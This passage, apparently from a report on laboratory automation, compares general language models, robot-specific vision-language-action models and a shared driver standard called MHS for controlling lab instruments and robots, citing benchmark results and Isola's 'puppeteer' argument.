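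Berman and colleagues tested general language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model, a type of robot-specific model. The combination did far better than the language models did when they controlled the arm directly, but it usually did worse than the robot-specific model alone, because the supervisors sometimes interfered with good actions. The best supervisors closed most of this gap and improved results on tasks that the robot-specific model could not do alone. The results support dividing the work in a laboratory so that the agent chooses the task and steps in after a failure, while the robot's model handles routine movements.

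A humanoid robot capable enough to press an instrument's buttons and read its screen could also compete with MHS, because the laboratory would not need a driver for that instrument. But a robot that works one instrument at a time is slower than software that can command twenty at once, and it cannot provide the fast timing signals that a laser-scanning microscope needs.

### General models as robot controllers

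Isola argues that general models such as Claude could spread through robotics faster than robot-specific ones. Robot-specific models usually run on the robot, and engineers adapt them to each type of machine. A general model, which Isola calls a "puppeteer", runs in the cloud and could control a car, a factory arm or any other connected machine.

Under this approach, the robot needs no new sensors, motors or processors. Its maker only has to let the model receive sensor data and send commands back, which may take just a software update. Every improvement to the model reaches all connected robots at once. Isola accepts that dedicated systems still perform far better on any one robot, so the advantage is that AI control could spread quickly. The model's lower reliability matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.

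In July, general models could control complex robots only with help. In tests by Berman and colleagues, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up after it had collapsed, though newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright. The models did better at steering a four-legged robot when a separate, pretrained controller handled the walking. On eleven navigation tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100.

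That is impressive for a general model but far too low for unattended laboratory work. But laboratory arms are easier to control than walking robots, because they do not have to balance and usually move plates between known positions. Models have also improved since July, as GPT-6 Astra's results on manipulation tasks show.

General models need a way to receive sensor data and send commands, which MHS could provide. Isola's argument therefore supports using MHS if robot makers want one connection that works with every model, but it supports using the makers' own interfaces if models get so good at using unfamiliar software that a common format saves little time.

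### Which approaches compete with MHS

Most of these approaches could use MHS, but each could also manage without it.

| Approach | How it could use MHS | When it would compete with MHS |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model in an automated laboratory | To reach new instruments | The laboratory's own software already connects everything |
| Robot-specific model | To receive tasks from an agent | The robot can work instruments by hand |
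| General model controlling a robot | To receive sensor data and send commands | The robot maker's own interface is good enough |
| Manufacturer's own agent software | To reach other companies' machines | It works only with that manufacturer's products |

Custom code may be the standard's most serious competitor. Better models will make such code quicker to write. If an agent can write a reliable driver for any instrument in ten minutes, a shared driver saves little time. A laboratory would still benefit from drivers that other people had tested, especially their safety limits, because a mistake in a new driver might go unnoticed until it damaged something.
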